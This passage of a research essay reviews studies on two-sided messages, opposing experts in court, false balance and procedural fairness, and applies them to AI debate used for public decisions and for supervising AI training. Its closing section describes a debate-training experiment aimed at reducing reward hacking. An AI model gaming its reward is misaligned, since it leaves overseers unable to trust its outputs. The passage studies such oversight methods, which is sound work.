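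The differences are small. O'Keefe found an average correlation of about 0.08 in favour of refutational messages over one-sided ones, and about 0.05 in favour of one-sided messages over those that only mentioned an objection. If half of an audience were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the refutational message persuaded 54% of its readers and the one-sided message 46%.

O'Keefe found that advertisers seemed more credible when they admitted a weakness without answering it, but they were no more persuasive. People can therefore trust a speaker more without becoming more confident in the speaker's position.

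O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, to see how much the results varied. Across both types of two-sided message, the average correlation was −0.002, practically zero, but they estimated that a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.277 and 0.273. By the conversion above, a two-sided message might persuade 27 percentage points more people than a one-sided message in one setting and 28 points fewer in another.

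They examined 30 such choices, and for 28 of them the plausible range included both positive and negative effects. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.225 and a plausible range from 0.040 to 0.395. The average for strong arguments over weak ones was no higher, at 0.190, and its range included zero. These averages come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough.

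Still, the finding about evidence is a reason for caution with AI debates, which usually contain more evidence than a single short argument. People may become surer because they have seen a lot of evidence, even if they haven't judged how good it is. (The amount of evidence can't explain everything, since confidence rose more after consultancy than after debate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.)

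A debate also differs from a two-sided message because the opponent chooses the objections, whereas a single speaker can choose ones that are easy to refute. Some of the credibility that speakers gain by admitting a weakness probably comes from doing so voluntarily, so a debater who concedes a point under attack may gain less.

The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study are closer to this older research. People accepted fewer of the AI's answers after reading both sides than after reading a one-sided defence, which fits the finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive. Accepting fewer was useful because half of the answers were wrong. Studies of message design rarely involve questions with a right answer, so they usually can't show whether people were better off for being persuaded.

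### Opposing experts in court

Courts rely on disagreement to help jurors decide questions they can't check themselves. In 1993, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges must keep unreliable science out of trials. The justices also expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from bad science that judges let through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, who describes the ruling in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, spent much of the next 30 years testing whether these safeguards work.

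To test this, researchers must vary the quality of the original evidence. An opposing expert could make jurors sensitive, so that they doubt only bad research, or sceptical, so that they doubt all research. The table shows invented figures for the two outcomes. A decision is right if the juror believes good research or rejects bad research.

| | Believe good research | Believe bad research | Right decisions if 90% of research is good | Right decisions if 90% of research is bad |
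|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 50% | 68% | 52% |
| Opponent makes jurors sceptical | 50% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| Opponent makes jurors sensitive | 70% | 20% | 71% | 79% |

A study that tested jurors only on bad research would find an improvement in both cases. But scepticism helps only if most of the research that reaches the courtroom is bad. If most of it is good, sceptical jurors make more mistakes than they would have made without an opposing expert.

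*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes an experiment that Levett and Kovera published in 2008. Members of the public read about a trial in which a defence expert presented either high-quality or low-quality research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution. The opposing testimony made these readers more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. As a result, more of them voted to convict, whether or not the research was valid and whether or not the opposing expert had criticised its methods. The mock jurors noticed the difference in research quality, but the opposing expert did not make them better at noticing it.

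*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three follow-up studies of why an opposing expert didn't help. The studies included a sexual harassment case and a murder trial, and a traditional opposing expert again made jurors doubt all expert testimony. Kovera's explanation is that an opposing expert leads jurors to question whether other scientists accept the research, so they doubt both experts. If AI debates had a similar effect, people would trust both debaters less, including the one who was right.

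Jurors also often become sceptical when an expert criticises an ordinary witness. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 pre-1995 studies in which experts explained why eyewitnesses make mistakes. In 10 of them, jurors became more sceptical of eyewitnesses. The reviewers could check for greater sensitivity in eight of the studies and found it in only two.

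Some kinds of criticism seem to help jurors tell good research from bad. Kovera reports that in a 2015 study, an opposing expert was effective when using a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the research and explain why they undermined its conclusion. Well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable.

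*Individual versus group decision making* also found a benefit from cross-examination. Mock jurors heard two experts whose research differed in quality, and the researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the better research. Jurors were more sensitive to the difference in quality when cross-examination exposed the weaker expert's flaws, partly because it made their deliberations more productive.

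AI debaters usually answer each other over several rounds, so a debate may be closer to cross-examination than to two experts testifying separately. The court experiments are roughly consistent with the prediction in the theory section that flaws people can check affect them differently from flaws they can't. A missing control group is easy to understand once somebody points it out. Jurors have more trouble assessing the reliability of an intelligence test, so criticism of it may come across as one more opinion.

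### How far a rebuttal can reduce belief

In Levett and Kovera's experiments, the problem was the opposing expert's effect on how people judged good research. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) summarises a larger experiment by Mitchell and Garrett, which compares different kinds of rebuttal but can't test that effect. Mitchell and Garrett gave 1,716 people a mock robbery trial, with or without a prosecution expert who testified about fingerprints.

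| What people heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Rebuttal: fingerprint analysis is subjective | 58% |
| Rebuttal: this comparison was inconclusive | 38% |
| Rebuttal: the prints rule the defendant out | 32% |

The prosecution expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A general warning about the method removed about a third of this increase, and a direct contradiction removed about 85% of it (calculated from the table). If jurors had considered the two experts equally reliable, the contradictory findings should have cancelled out and left the rate near 24%, which is fairly close to the rate observed.

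Mitchell and Garrett did not vary whether the fingerprint evidence was sound. If the prints really were the defendant's, the rebuttal led people away from the truth. The general warning resembles AI companies' notices to users that their products can make mistakes. An opponent who offers a specific contrary answer will probably have a much bigger effect than such a notice, whether that answer is right or wrong.

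A contradiction from a human expert may also deserve more weight than one from an AI debater. Experts risk their reputations when they testify, and somebody had to find one willing to say the prints didn't match. Researchers can assign an AI debater to deny anything. Jurors know that lawyers choose their witnesses, but users may not know that developers told one AI debater to disagree.

A missing rebuttal can also mislead people. Hans describes an asbestos trial in which several plaintiffs had a lung disease to varying degrees. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. Jurors had reasonably assumed that the other side would object if it had grounds to. A judge in an AI debate could make the same mistake when one debater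 misses a flaw in the other's argument.

Records of real trials are somewhat more encouraging than the experiments. In 50 civil trials in Arizona, which lets jurors question witnesses, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about the experts' credentials or experience, and a third were about causation. In other research, judges privately recorded the verdict they would have given, and they agreed with the jury in 78% of cases. They disagreed no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. But Hans points out that judges can be wrong too, so agreement with a judge doesn't prove the jury was right.

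Hans and colleagues also tested mock jurors' understanding of DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. Jurors with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most. The chat-room discussions in Carro and colleagues' experiments brought no such improvement, but participants there, unlike jurors, did not have to reach agreement.

### False balance and conflict among scientists

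Courts hear both sides however strong the evidence is for either. Critics of journalism accuse reporters of "false balance" for doing the same with scientific questions on which nearly all experts agree.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads people who already have the correct figures. All participants saw a full count of the experts on a panel who supported each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Koehler had climate change in mind, but the University of Waterloo reports that the experiments were about economic issues and film reviews.

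The two comments gave participants no new information about the size of the majority. Yet participants who read them distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, those participants were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. This experiment did have a standard of accuracy, because the count shown to participants gave the right answer.

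*Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes a later study that did use climate change. The study found that balanced coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. The effect didn't depend on who expressed the contrary view, but the article reports that people gave that view less weight when they also read a statement emphasising how widely experts agree.

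This can be consistent with Koehler's finding that a full count did not prevent the distortion, because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who had only the count with people who also had the comments. The climate study compared people who read a contrary view with and without the consensus statement. A consensus statement could reduce the influence of a contrary view without eliminating it. Some news organisations, including the BBC, have adopted a similar remedy, in which journalists quote both sides and add where most experts stand. University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting.

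A debate with one AI on each side represents both sides equally, however settled the question is. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, debates about COVID-19 made people more accurate on average, so this format doesn't necessarily lead people to the wrong answer. But the experiments didn't measure how much people thought scientists agreed. Someone could reach the right answer and still wrongly think that experts are split over it.

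When scientists really disagree, reports of it tend to make people less trusting. Gustafson and Rice (2020) compared experiments on different kinds of uncertainty in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*. Disagreement among scientists generally had negative effects on outcomes such as belief and credibility, while numerical uncertainty, such as an error range, had positive effects or none. People may see an error range as a sign of care and a disagreement as a sign that somebody is incompetent or biased.

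Lower trust is sometimes the right response, since at least one party to a factual disagreement is wrong. Averages like these don't show whether people lose more trust when the disagreement is a better sign of error. It is also unclear whether people would respond to AI systems the same way. They may suspect that a scientist who disagrees with colleagues has a financial interest, but attribute the same behaviour in a chatbot to its instructions.

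### Televised arguments

How people disagree can affect trust too, even if their arguments stay the same. Mutz and Reeves (2005), in *The New Videomalaise*, hired actors to play two political candidates in a televised discussion. The candidates made the same arguments in two versions, but in one they were polite and in the other they interrupted, raised their voices and showed contempt for each other. People who watched the rude version had less trust in politicians and the political system afterwards, although they found it more entertaining.

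These viewers were spectators, so they are a better guide to how people might react to a video of two chatbots arguing than the judges in most AI debate experiments are. They lost trust in politics in general as well as in the two candidates.

AI debaters are usually polite, so they may avoid this effect. Their politeness might also explain why most of the pilot group in *Shaping Opinion* considered an AI exchange more truthful than human political debate. If so, the group gave the AI credit for politeness, which has little to do with truth. Developers who want to hold an audience's attention would have a reason to make their debaters ruder.

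Mutz and Reeves did not test whether the rude version made viewers worse at judging the arguments. Research on real election debates has come closer to measuring accuracy. In 2003, Benoit, Hansen and Verser combined many studies of US presidential debates and found that viewers learned more about the candidates' positions. Viewers' beliefs about what a candidate proposes can be marked right or wrong, which is usually not possible for their choice of candidate.

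### Mixed evidence and existing opinions

People who already hold an opinion may use a disagreement to reinforce it. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one that found it deters murder and one that found it doesn't. As Hans recounts, each group thought the study supporting its own side was more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups reported views that were further apart than before.

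The experiment is often cited as a reason not to expect balanced evidence to bring people's views closer together. Its two findings have not held up equally well. Other researchers have also found that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views. In a study Hans describes, both law students and state court judges did this with research on the death penalty.

The evidence that people's views move apart is weaker. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) asked participants to report how much their opinions had changed. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) instead compared ratings from before and after participants saw the evidence, and did not find the same movement towards the extremes. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one based on the 1979 design. On average,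 people moved in the direction of the evidence they received, including those who had initially held the opposing view.

People can rate an opposing study as weaker without becoming surer of their own view. Someone with good reasons to believe that the death penalty doesn't deter murder may reasonably suspect an error in a study that finds it does. They can discount that study heavily and still become a little less sure. But it would be irrational to expect to become surer whatever the evidence turned out to be, as explained in the theory section.

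The same distinction helps in interpreting a result from Rahman and colleagues' AI debates, where judges with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong became more confident even after hearing the case for the right answer. The rise may reflect who was counted rather than polarisation, because the researchers defined the group by its final answers. Judges who found the opposing case persuasive could switch sides and drop out of the group, leaving those who found it unconvincing. The group's average confidence could then rise even if the debate moved judges towards the truth overall. A fairer test of polarisation would include everyone who began with a wrong answer and count the judges who switched.

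### Trust in the speakers and confidence in an answer

The table compares the main situations in this research. The last column shows whether researchers could tell if people had become more accurate and, if so, what they found.

| Situation | Main effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker answers an objection | Slightly more persuasive | Rarely measured |
| A speaker mentions an objection without answering it | Slightly less persuasive, but more credible in advertising | Rarely measured |
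| An opposing expert testifies | Less trust in both experts | Measured by research quality; usually no better |
| An opponent demonstrates a flaw step by step | Jurors doubt the flawed research | Measured by research quality; better |
| News quotes one expert per side | People see less agreement among experts | Measured against the expert count; worse |
| Politicians argue rudely on television | Less trust in politicians and the political system | Not measured |
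| Readers see mixed studies on the death penalty | Each side prefers the study that supports it | No agreed right answer |

Trust rose mainly when one speaker seemed candid, and it usually fell when separate people contradicted each other. People became more confident in the AI debate experiments, but the two sets of findings may not conflict. The human studies mostly measured trust in the speakers, or in experts and politicians in general, while the AI experiments measured how sure people were of their own answers. A juror who decides that both experts are unreliable may still feel certain about the verdict.

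The same could happen after an AI debate. Researchers who measured trust in the debaters as well as confidence would also need to vary the quality of the losing side's case, as Levett and Kovera varied the quality of the research. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people had learned to recognise a bad argument or had become suspicious of AI in general.

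## Procedural fairness and public legitimacy

Like the tenant in the first section, people may accept a decision that goes against them because both sides had a hearing. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. If AI debates have a similar effect, people could become more willing to accept a decision without becoming any surer that it is correct.

### Two ways to run a trial

Much of the research on procedural fairness began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They compared adversarial trials, in which each side gathers evidence and argues its own case, with inquisitorial trials, in which the judge controls the inquiry. An AI debate resembles an adversarial trial, while a single AI that investigates a question and reports what it finds on both sides is closer to an inquisitorial one.

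Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut (1974) tested how people react to adversarial and inquisitorial trials. Diamond and Zeisel (1977) describe the experiment in their review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*. Participants were accused of business espionage in a mock case. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and others didn't know. Each was tried under one of the two systems and then heard a verdict. Both participants and observers preferred the adversarial trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) report that people also thought a procedure was fairer if it let them argue their case, even when the result went against them.

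LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tested what defendants and observers liked about adversarial trials. He put 99 students on trial for something they believed they hadn't done, while another 124 students watched. He used four procedures, which added the features of an adversarial trial one at a time. The observers are the better guide to public opinion, since most people who hear about an official decision took no part in it.

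| Procedure | Two attorneys | Attorney sides with the defendant | Defendant chooses the attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | No | No | No |
| Double investigator | Yes | No | No |
| Assigned adversary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choice adversary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defendants were significantly more satisfied than under the single investigator only when the procedure had all three features. Observers were more satisfied with two attorneys than with one. Whose side the attorneys were on and who had chosen them made no significant difference to observers' satisfaction.

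If people respond to AI systems in the same way, the mere presence of two debaters could reassure spectators, even if one company built both and decided what each should argue. But LaTour measured satisfaction, which is not quite the same as thinking that a decision deserves to be followed. People also rated the procedure more favourably after an acquittal.

People's preferences also depend on how strong their case is. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, describe an earlier experiment in which some people knew the evidence favoured them, some knew it was against them, and others didn't know which side it favoured. All three groups liked the adversarial procedure best. But people with the evidence against them liked adversarial trials and bargaining more than people with the evidence on their side did, and liked investigator-led procedures less. This makes sense if a contest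 gives a weak case a better chance. The popularity of adversarial trials is therefore not a sign that they are more accurate.

Diamond and Zeisel objected mainly that the participants in this research were students, who might be less willing than other adults to hand control to an authority, and that the inquisitorial trials in the experiments were sometimes "only parodies of the real world". In real European courts, lawyers for both sides suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments compared two extremes, so they can't show which real system people would prefer, or whether they would like something in between more than either.

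Later research has answered the first objection better than the second. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews studies of litigants, taxpayers, employees and people stopped by the police, and concludes that people in many countries care about fair process. The preference for adversarial trials is less universal. Students in England, France and Germany shared it in Thibaut and Walker's experiments, but in a 2003 study, Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial system and considered it fairer. People in Asian countries tend to be split between adversarial trials and mediation. People also rate inquisitorial procedures more highly when they get a chance to speak.

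### Truth and justice

Thibaut and Walker also studied how the two systems affect the evidence that reaches a judge. In one experiment, participants acted as attorneys and "bought" facts about a case. Some earned a reward for helping the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and others for winning their client's case. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, those working for a client passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their side, while those working for the court passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion.

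An opponent reduced this bias somewhat. Attorneys who worked for a client presented the evidence less selectively when they faced another client's attorney than when they faced one who worked for the court. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the attorneys expected a rival to reveal the damaging facts anyway. But attorneys also searched harder when only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, which could make the two sides look more evenly matched than they were.

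An adversarial format reduced the influence of prejudice in one experiment. All participants heard the same 50 statements about a case, 25 suggesting that an action was lawful and 25 that it wasn't. Half the participants had first read about similar cases in which the action was usually unlawful. This background influenced verdicts more when one presenter read all 50 statements than when two opposing presenters read 25 each. Diamond and Zeisel's explanation is that people listen more critically when they expect a speaker to be biased, and relax when a single speaker seems balanced.

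That experiment resembles the one proposed earlier for AI, in which people would read the same points from either two opponents or one source. It measured bias in verdicts, not whether the dispute made people more confident. Still, it suggests that dividing the same information between two speakers can make people rely less on what they already believed.

Despite this result, Thibaut and Walker did not recommend adversarial procedures for settling questions of fact. In a 1978 article, they distinguished "cognitive conflicts", in which everyone benefits from finding the right answer, from "conflicts of interest", in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They thought an inquisitorial body should decide cognitive conflicts, and their main example was scientific questions. They reserved adversarial procedures for conflicts of interest, in which they included all ordinary legal cases. On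 this view, debate is the wrong procedure for the questions in most AI debate experiments, such as whether a technology exists or a medical claim is true.

Many disputes contain both kinds of question. Sevier gives the example of Mary Churukian, who collided with another car at an intersection on a misty night. The defence asked about her speed, her sleep and whether she had been drinking. Her lawyer emphasised how hard the crossing would have been for anyone. In 1959, a Michigan Supreme Court judge wrote that the case involved facts such as visibility and speed, but that the ultimate question was "a matter of human judgment". For rare disputes that mix the two, Thibaut and Walker proposed separate stages, first to find the facts and then to decide what would be fair. MacCoun doubts that such a tidy division works in practice.

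In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014), people thought the adversarial legal system produced more justice but less truth than the inquisitorial system. They also thought the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and the inquisitorial system more truth than justice. These are people's impressions, not measurements of how often either system gets the facts right.

A second study found that litigants' views of how well the adversarial system served truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. This is a reason to doubt that an open contest will console the losing side. Losers may well prefer a trial in which they can argue, as the 1974 experiment suggests, but they may also doubt it more if they judge it by its result.

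In experiments published in 2020, Sevier found that the public doesn't treat all legal cases as conflicts of interest. People thought a murder case was mainly about truth when the question was who did it, and mainly about justice when the question was the punishment. They were more willing to accept a court and its decision when the procedure suited the question, for example when an inquisitorial procedure settled a dispute about facts. If this applies to AI, people might see a factual finding as more legitimate when it comes from a careful investigation rather than a debate.

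The United States once considered using contests to settle scientific disputes. In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Kantrowitz and others proposed a "science court" to keep factual questions apart from politics. President Ford's administration set up a task force, which held a contentious public hearing in Leesburg, Virginia, in 1976. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from moral and political questions, and some worried that cross-examination would increase costs and make the facts harder to find. President Carter's administration was less enthusiastic, and the planned test case never took place, so nobody learned whether the public would accept the court's findings.

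### Being heard without having influence

Thibaut and Walker thought that people wanted to present their own evidence because it gave them some control over the result. If so, people should not value a chance to speak once the decision is final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990, in an experiment that MacCoun describes.

In one experiment, students did a work task and an experimenter set their workload. One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their opinions, and then received a schedule closer to what they had asked for. For a third group, the experimenter announced a schedule, said it was final, and invited comments anyway. He listened, then calmly repeated the original decision.

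Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest. But those who spoke when it was too late to matter still rated it as fairer than those who had no say. They also felt that they had more control, although the experimenter had told them plainly that they had none. This is the clearest demonstration of the voice effect, in which being heard makes a decision seem fairer even if it can't change the outcome. (The students who spoke early also saw the experimenter move towards their view, so their higher ratings are not due to timing alone.)

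Unlike Thibaut and Walker, Tom Tyler and Allan Lind attribute the effect to people using procedures to judge their standing in a group. A neutral authority that listens politely shows people that they matter, whatever it decides. This fits MacCoun's finding that people who feel excluded from a group care less about whether its procedures are fair.

The affected person may not speak at all in an AI debate, so whether the debate can produce a voice effect depends on why people value being heard. If they want to influence the result, an AI debater could be a good substitute, since it may argue their case better than they could. People already use lawyers for this reason. If they want recognition, a debater they never chose or instructed probably offers very little.

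MacCoun's evidence from New Jersey suggests that representation alone often isn't enough. In the 1980s, the state introduced quick, informal arbitration hearings for car accident claims worth up to $15,000. Officials expected to save time by keeping cases out of court, but few cases had gone to trial anyway. The hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, litigants most often said they chose a hearing to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money.

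The listener's behaviour matters too. A strip club owner in Los Angeles had a lawyer speak for him at an official hearing, but members of the city council visibly ignored the presentation and then ruled against him. A state appeals court ruled that citizens have a right to "courteous treatment". It is unclear whether people would feel heard by an AI judge, which can quote every point in a submission even if nobody at the public body has read it.

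LaTour's results suggest that defendants and observers may judge AI debaters differently. His defendants were significantly more satisfied only when they had their own attorney and had chosen that attorney themselves. Developers might come closest to this by letting a claimant instruct the debater, correct its account and reject a bad argument. Observers seemed satisfied with any two attorneys, so they might not notice if a claimant could do none of these things.

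### How far fair treatment goes when people lose

Outside the laboratory, people's opinion of a procedure often predicts whether they accept its result. Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), whose work MacCoun reviews, studied litigants in nine US states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. The litigants' decisions were more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing had been (coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

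It is easier to say in a survey that you accept a decision than to obey it. In a Californian study by Tyler and Huo (2002), people's acceptance of decisions by the police and courts was related to how far they trusted the authorities' motives (0.46), how fairly the authorities had treated them (0.32) and, much more weakly, how fair the outcome was (0.09). All three were only weakly related to a direct measure of compliance (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07, respectively). Tyler and Huo point out that force or fear of punishment can also make people comply.

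These studies can't prove that fair treatment caused people to accept the results. People who already respect a court may be more likely to think it treated them fairly. MacCoun thinks the influence almost certainly runs both ways. Experiments support at least part of the effect of fair treatment. For example, Ansems, van den Bos and Mak asked 239 people to imagine being the defendant in a criminal hearing with a fair or an unfair procedure. They again found support for the fair process effect, within limits.

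A fair procedure doesn't always make a decision seem fair, and this limit matters especially for AI debate. In 2001, Skitka and Houston described trials to people and varied how fair the proceedings were. In an ambiguous case, a fair trial made the verdict seem fairer. But when people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial was.

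Procedure seems to matter most when people don't know the right answer. Lind and van den Bos argue that people use fair treatment as a substitute for information they lack. In their experiments, having a say made less difference when people knew whether the authority was trustworthy or what others had received.

Trusting an authority because its procedure seems fair is reasonable up to a point, because honest authorities probably do run fairer hearings on average. But a procedure that looks fair and is inaccurate could most easily mislead people who can't check the answer, and debate exists for questions of that kind. A bad decision would soon discredit the debate if people could check it, but when they can't, they might go on accepting decisions because both sides were heard.

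Moral convictions can also matter more than fair procedure. In another of Skitka's studies, people's moral convictions predicted better than their views of the procedure's fairness whether they would accept a threatening decision by the Supreme Court or a legislature. A debate between AI systems might therefore make people more willing to accept a decision about a parking dispute but have little effect on whether they accept one about abortion.

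### Fair procedures that pacify people

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's wish to be heard and treated with dignity helps them live with decisions they dislike, but it also means authorities can win acceptance of an unjust result by offering a polite hearing instead of changing it.

MacCoun tells the story of a woman whose lawyer had negotiated a settlement at a meeting she didn't attend. The lawyer feared that she would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make meetings with clients more formal, so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

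The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote in 1952 that after a con artist has taken a victim's money, an accomplice may stay behind to "cool the mark out", consoling the victim so that he goes home quietly instead of calling the police. Goffman thought that complaints departments in shops often do the same. An AI debate could too. A claimant who reads six well-written turns of argument about her case may feel that somebody has taken it seriously, even if the system would have reached the same result without the debate.

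Some critics go further and describe people's satisfaction with fair procedures as "false consciousness", a Marxist term for failing to see how a system works against one's own interests. The difficulty is that researchers must then claim to understand people's interests better than the people do. The evidence doesn't fully fit this view either. If fair procedures mainly pacified the disadvantaged, minorities should care about them the most. But union members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society were less influenced by fair treatment than others.

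Fair process also has value apart from its results. Many of the litigants in New Jersey wanted a hearing for its own sake, not as a substitute for money, and it would be odd to call them deceived because they got one. Societies must make some decisions that leave one side worse off, and it is better if the losers can accept them without force. People who receive long prison sentences are more satisfied with the legal process when they think the decision-makers were honest and unbiased, which is a good reason to be satisfied if it is true.

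To study the problem without deciding what people ought to want, MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. The students who commented on a final decision wrongly felt they had gained some control. The woman in the courtroom was misled only if she thought her testimony could change the settlement. For an AI debate, researchers could ask people how often the debate changes the decision and how often the decision is correct, then compare their answers with the record.

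### People who took no part

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Only the members get to state their views and try to persuade each other, so the voice effect can't easily explain why people who only hear about the assembly would accept its recommendations.

The closest comparison in MacCoun's review is research on juries. In 1988, he and Tyler found that Americans strongly preferred trial by jury to trial by a judge. Respondents considered the traditional jury, whose 12 members must all agree, more accurate and thorough as well as fairer and more representative of the community. For minor cases such as shoplifting, they preferred a quicker procedure. People can therefore value a procedure they don't take part in, partly because the participants seem to represent them. A citizens' assembly could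 benefit from this, but two AI debaters probably can't.

Telling people that a procedure is fair may achieve less. In 1993, Mondak told some people that the US Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures and found no effect on how legitimate they thought the court was. MacCoun considers this weaker evidence than experiments with invented cases, since a short description can't change how a real court behaves. But most people learn about official procedures from short descriptions. Mondak's participants were in much the same position as someone who reads in a news story that an assembly or an AI debate preceded a decision.

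A survey experiment on an assembly needs to include people who dislike its conclusion. Suppose that when ministers decide alone, 60% of people who like the decision accept it, compared with 30% of those who dislike it, and that these figures rise to 65% and 40% when an assembly recommends the same decision. In this invented example, the assembly raises acceptance among people who dislike the decision, but they are still less likely to accept it than people who like it are when ministers decide alone. A study that reported only the average rise would hide this gap.

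The same design would work for AI. Suppose a city's housing office had two AI systems argue over whether a tenant qualifies for a larger flat before an official decided. This example is also invented, and none of the studies described so far involved a public body that uses AI debate. Researchers could tell people about the decision and vary whether AI systems or human advocates had argued the case, whether there was any debate, and whether the tenant won. They could also vary when they ask people about the procedure, as in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, another experiment with students on trial. Some participants answered questions about the trial before they heard the verdict and others afterwards, which helps to separate their opinion of the procedure from their reaction to the result.

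The studies of AI disagreement in earlier sections measured confidence, trust and reliance, not whether people would accept an official decision. Someone can find an AI exchange truthful and still object to its use in a decision about their own housing.

### From acceptance to good reasons for acceptance

Whether people have good reason to accept a decision depends on the procedure behind it, including how often it is right, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether anyone can correct its mistakes. A public body could raise acceptance of its decisions without improving any of these.

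Worse, greater acceptance can hide errors, because people who feel well treated complain less, and complaints are one of the main ways organisations find out about mistakes. In a study of 996 people who had lost their jobs, Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) found that workers' decisions to sue for wrongful dismissal were more strongly related to how the employer had treated them at the end of the job than to how much money they could expect to win.

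Suppose an office wrongly rejects 500 people a year. If 40% of them appeal and all win, the office reverses 200 decisions. It then introduces an AI debate that seems fair but makes the decisions no more accurate. Only 20% of the wrongly rejected people now appeal, so the office reverses 100 decisions. Errors seem to have halved if the office counts only reversals, but the number of people left with a wrong decision has risen from 300 to 400.

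To avoid this, the office would have to check a random sample of all its decisions, including undisputed ones. If 5% of decisions were wrong, an audit of 200 would find about 10 errors. But 10 errors in 200 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 9%, so the office should publish how many cases the auditors checked and how often they do so, as well as the error rate. The auditors should reach their own conclusions before seeing the debate, since it might persuade them too.

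An overall error rate can also hide large differences between types of case. A debate might work well for deciding whether a tenant lived at an address, which documents can settle, but badly for deciding whether a medical condition requires an extra room. The error rate on similar cases is therefore much more useful to a particular tenant. Some questions, such as how severe a penalty should be, may have no agreed right answer. For those, the office could report how often it treated similar cases differently.

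People would also need to know who chose the debaters, whether both used the same model, who decided what each would argue, and whether the claimant could add or correct anything. LaTour's observers paid little attention to who had chosen the attorneys, so mentioning these facts in a long policy document may not be enough. It would help to explain why they matter. For example, two copies of one model may share a mistake that neither will point out.

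Because of the voice effect, an office that invites claimants to comment should also tell them whether the decision is still open and publish how often comments change decisions. A claimant who knows that comments change 1 decision in 200 can still choose to comment, for the record or for her own satisfaction, without mistaking that for influence over the decision.

Disclosure works only if people use it. Researchers could test this by telling viewers different track records before a debate, as the theory section proposes, but asking how willing they are to accept the result instead of how confident they are in it. If people are equally willing to accept the result whatever the record, their acceptance doesn't depend on accuracy. The experiments by Lind and van den Bos offer some hope, since people relied less on having a say when they already knew whether an authority was trustworthy. Koehler's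 study of false balance is less encouraging, because two comments weakened the effect of giving people an exact count of experts. A lively debate might likewise weaken the effect of a published error rate.

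## What the findings mean for supervising AI by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI, and that is still its main intended use. Suppose a developer has a model whose work people can't easily check, such as long proofs or large computer programs. Two copies of the model argue over a piece of work, and a judge decides which one won. Training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the winning arguments. After many thousands of rounds, the model should have learned to do work that stands up to criticism. A developer can also use a single debate to decide whether to approve one answer, for example whether to run a program an AI has written.

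### From a verdict to a reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, "Alice", solved a problem, and another, "Bob", criticised the solution. A weaker model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

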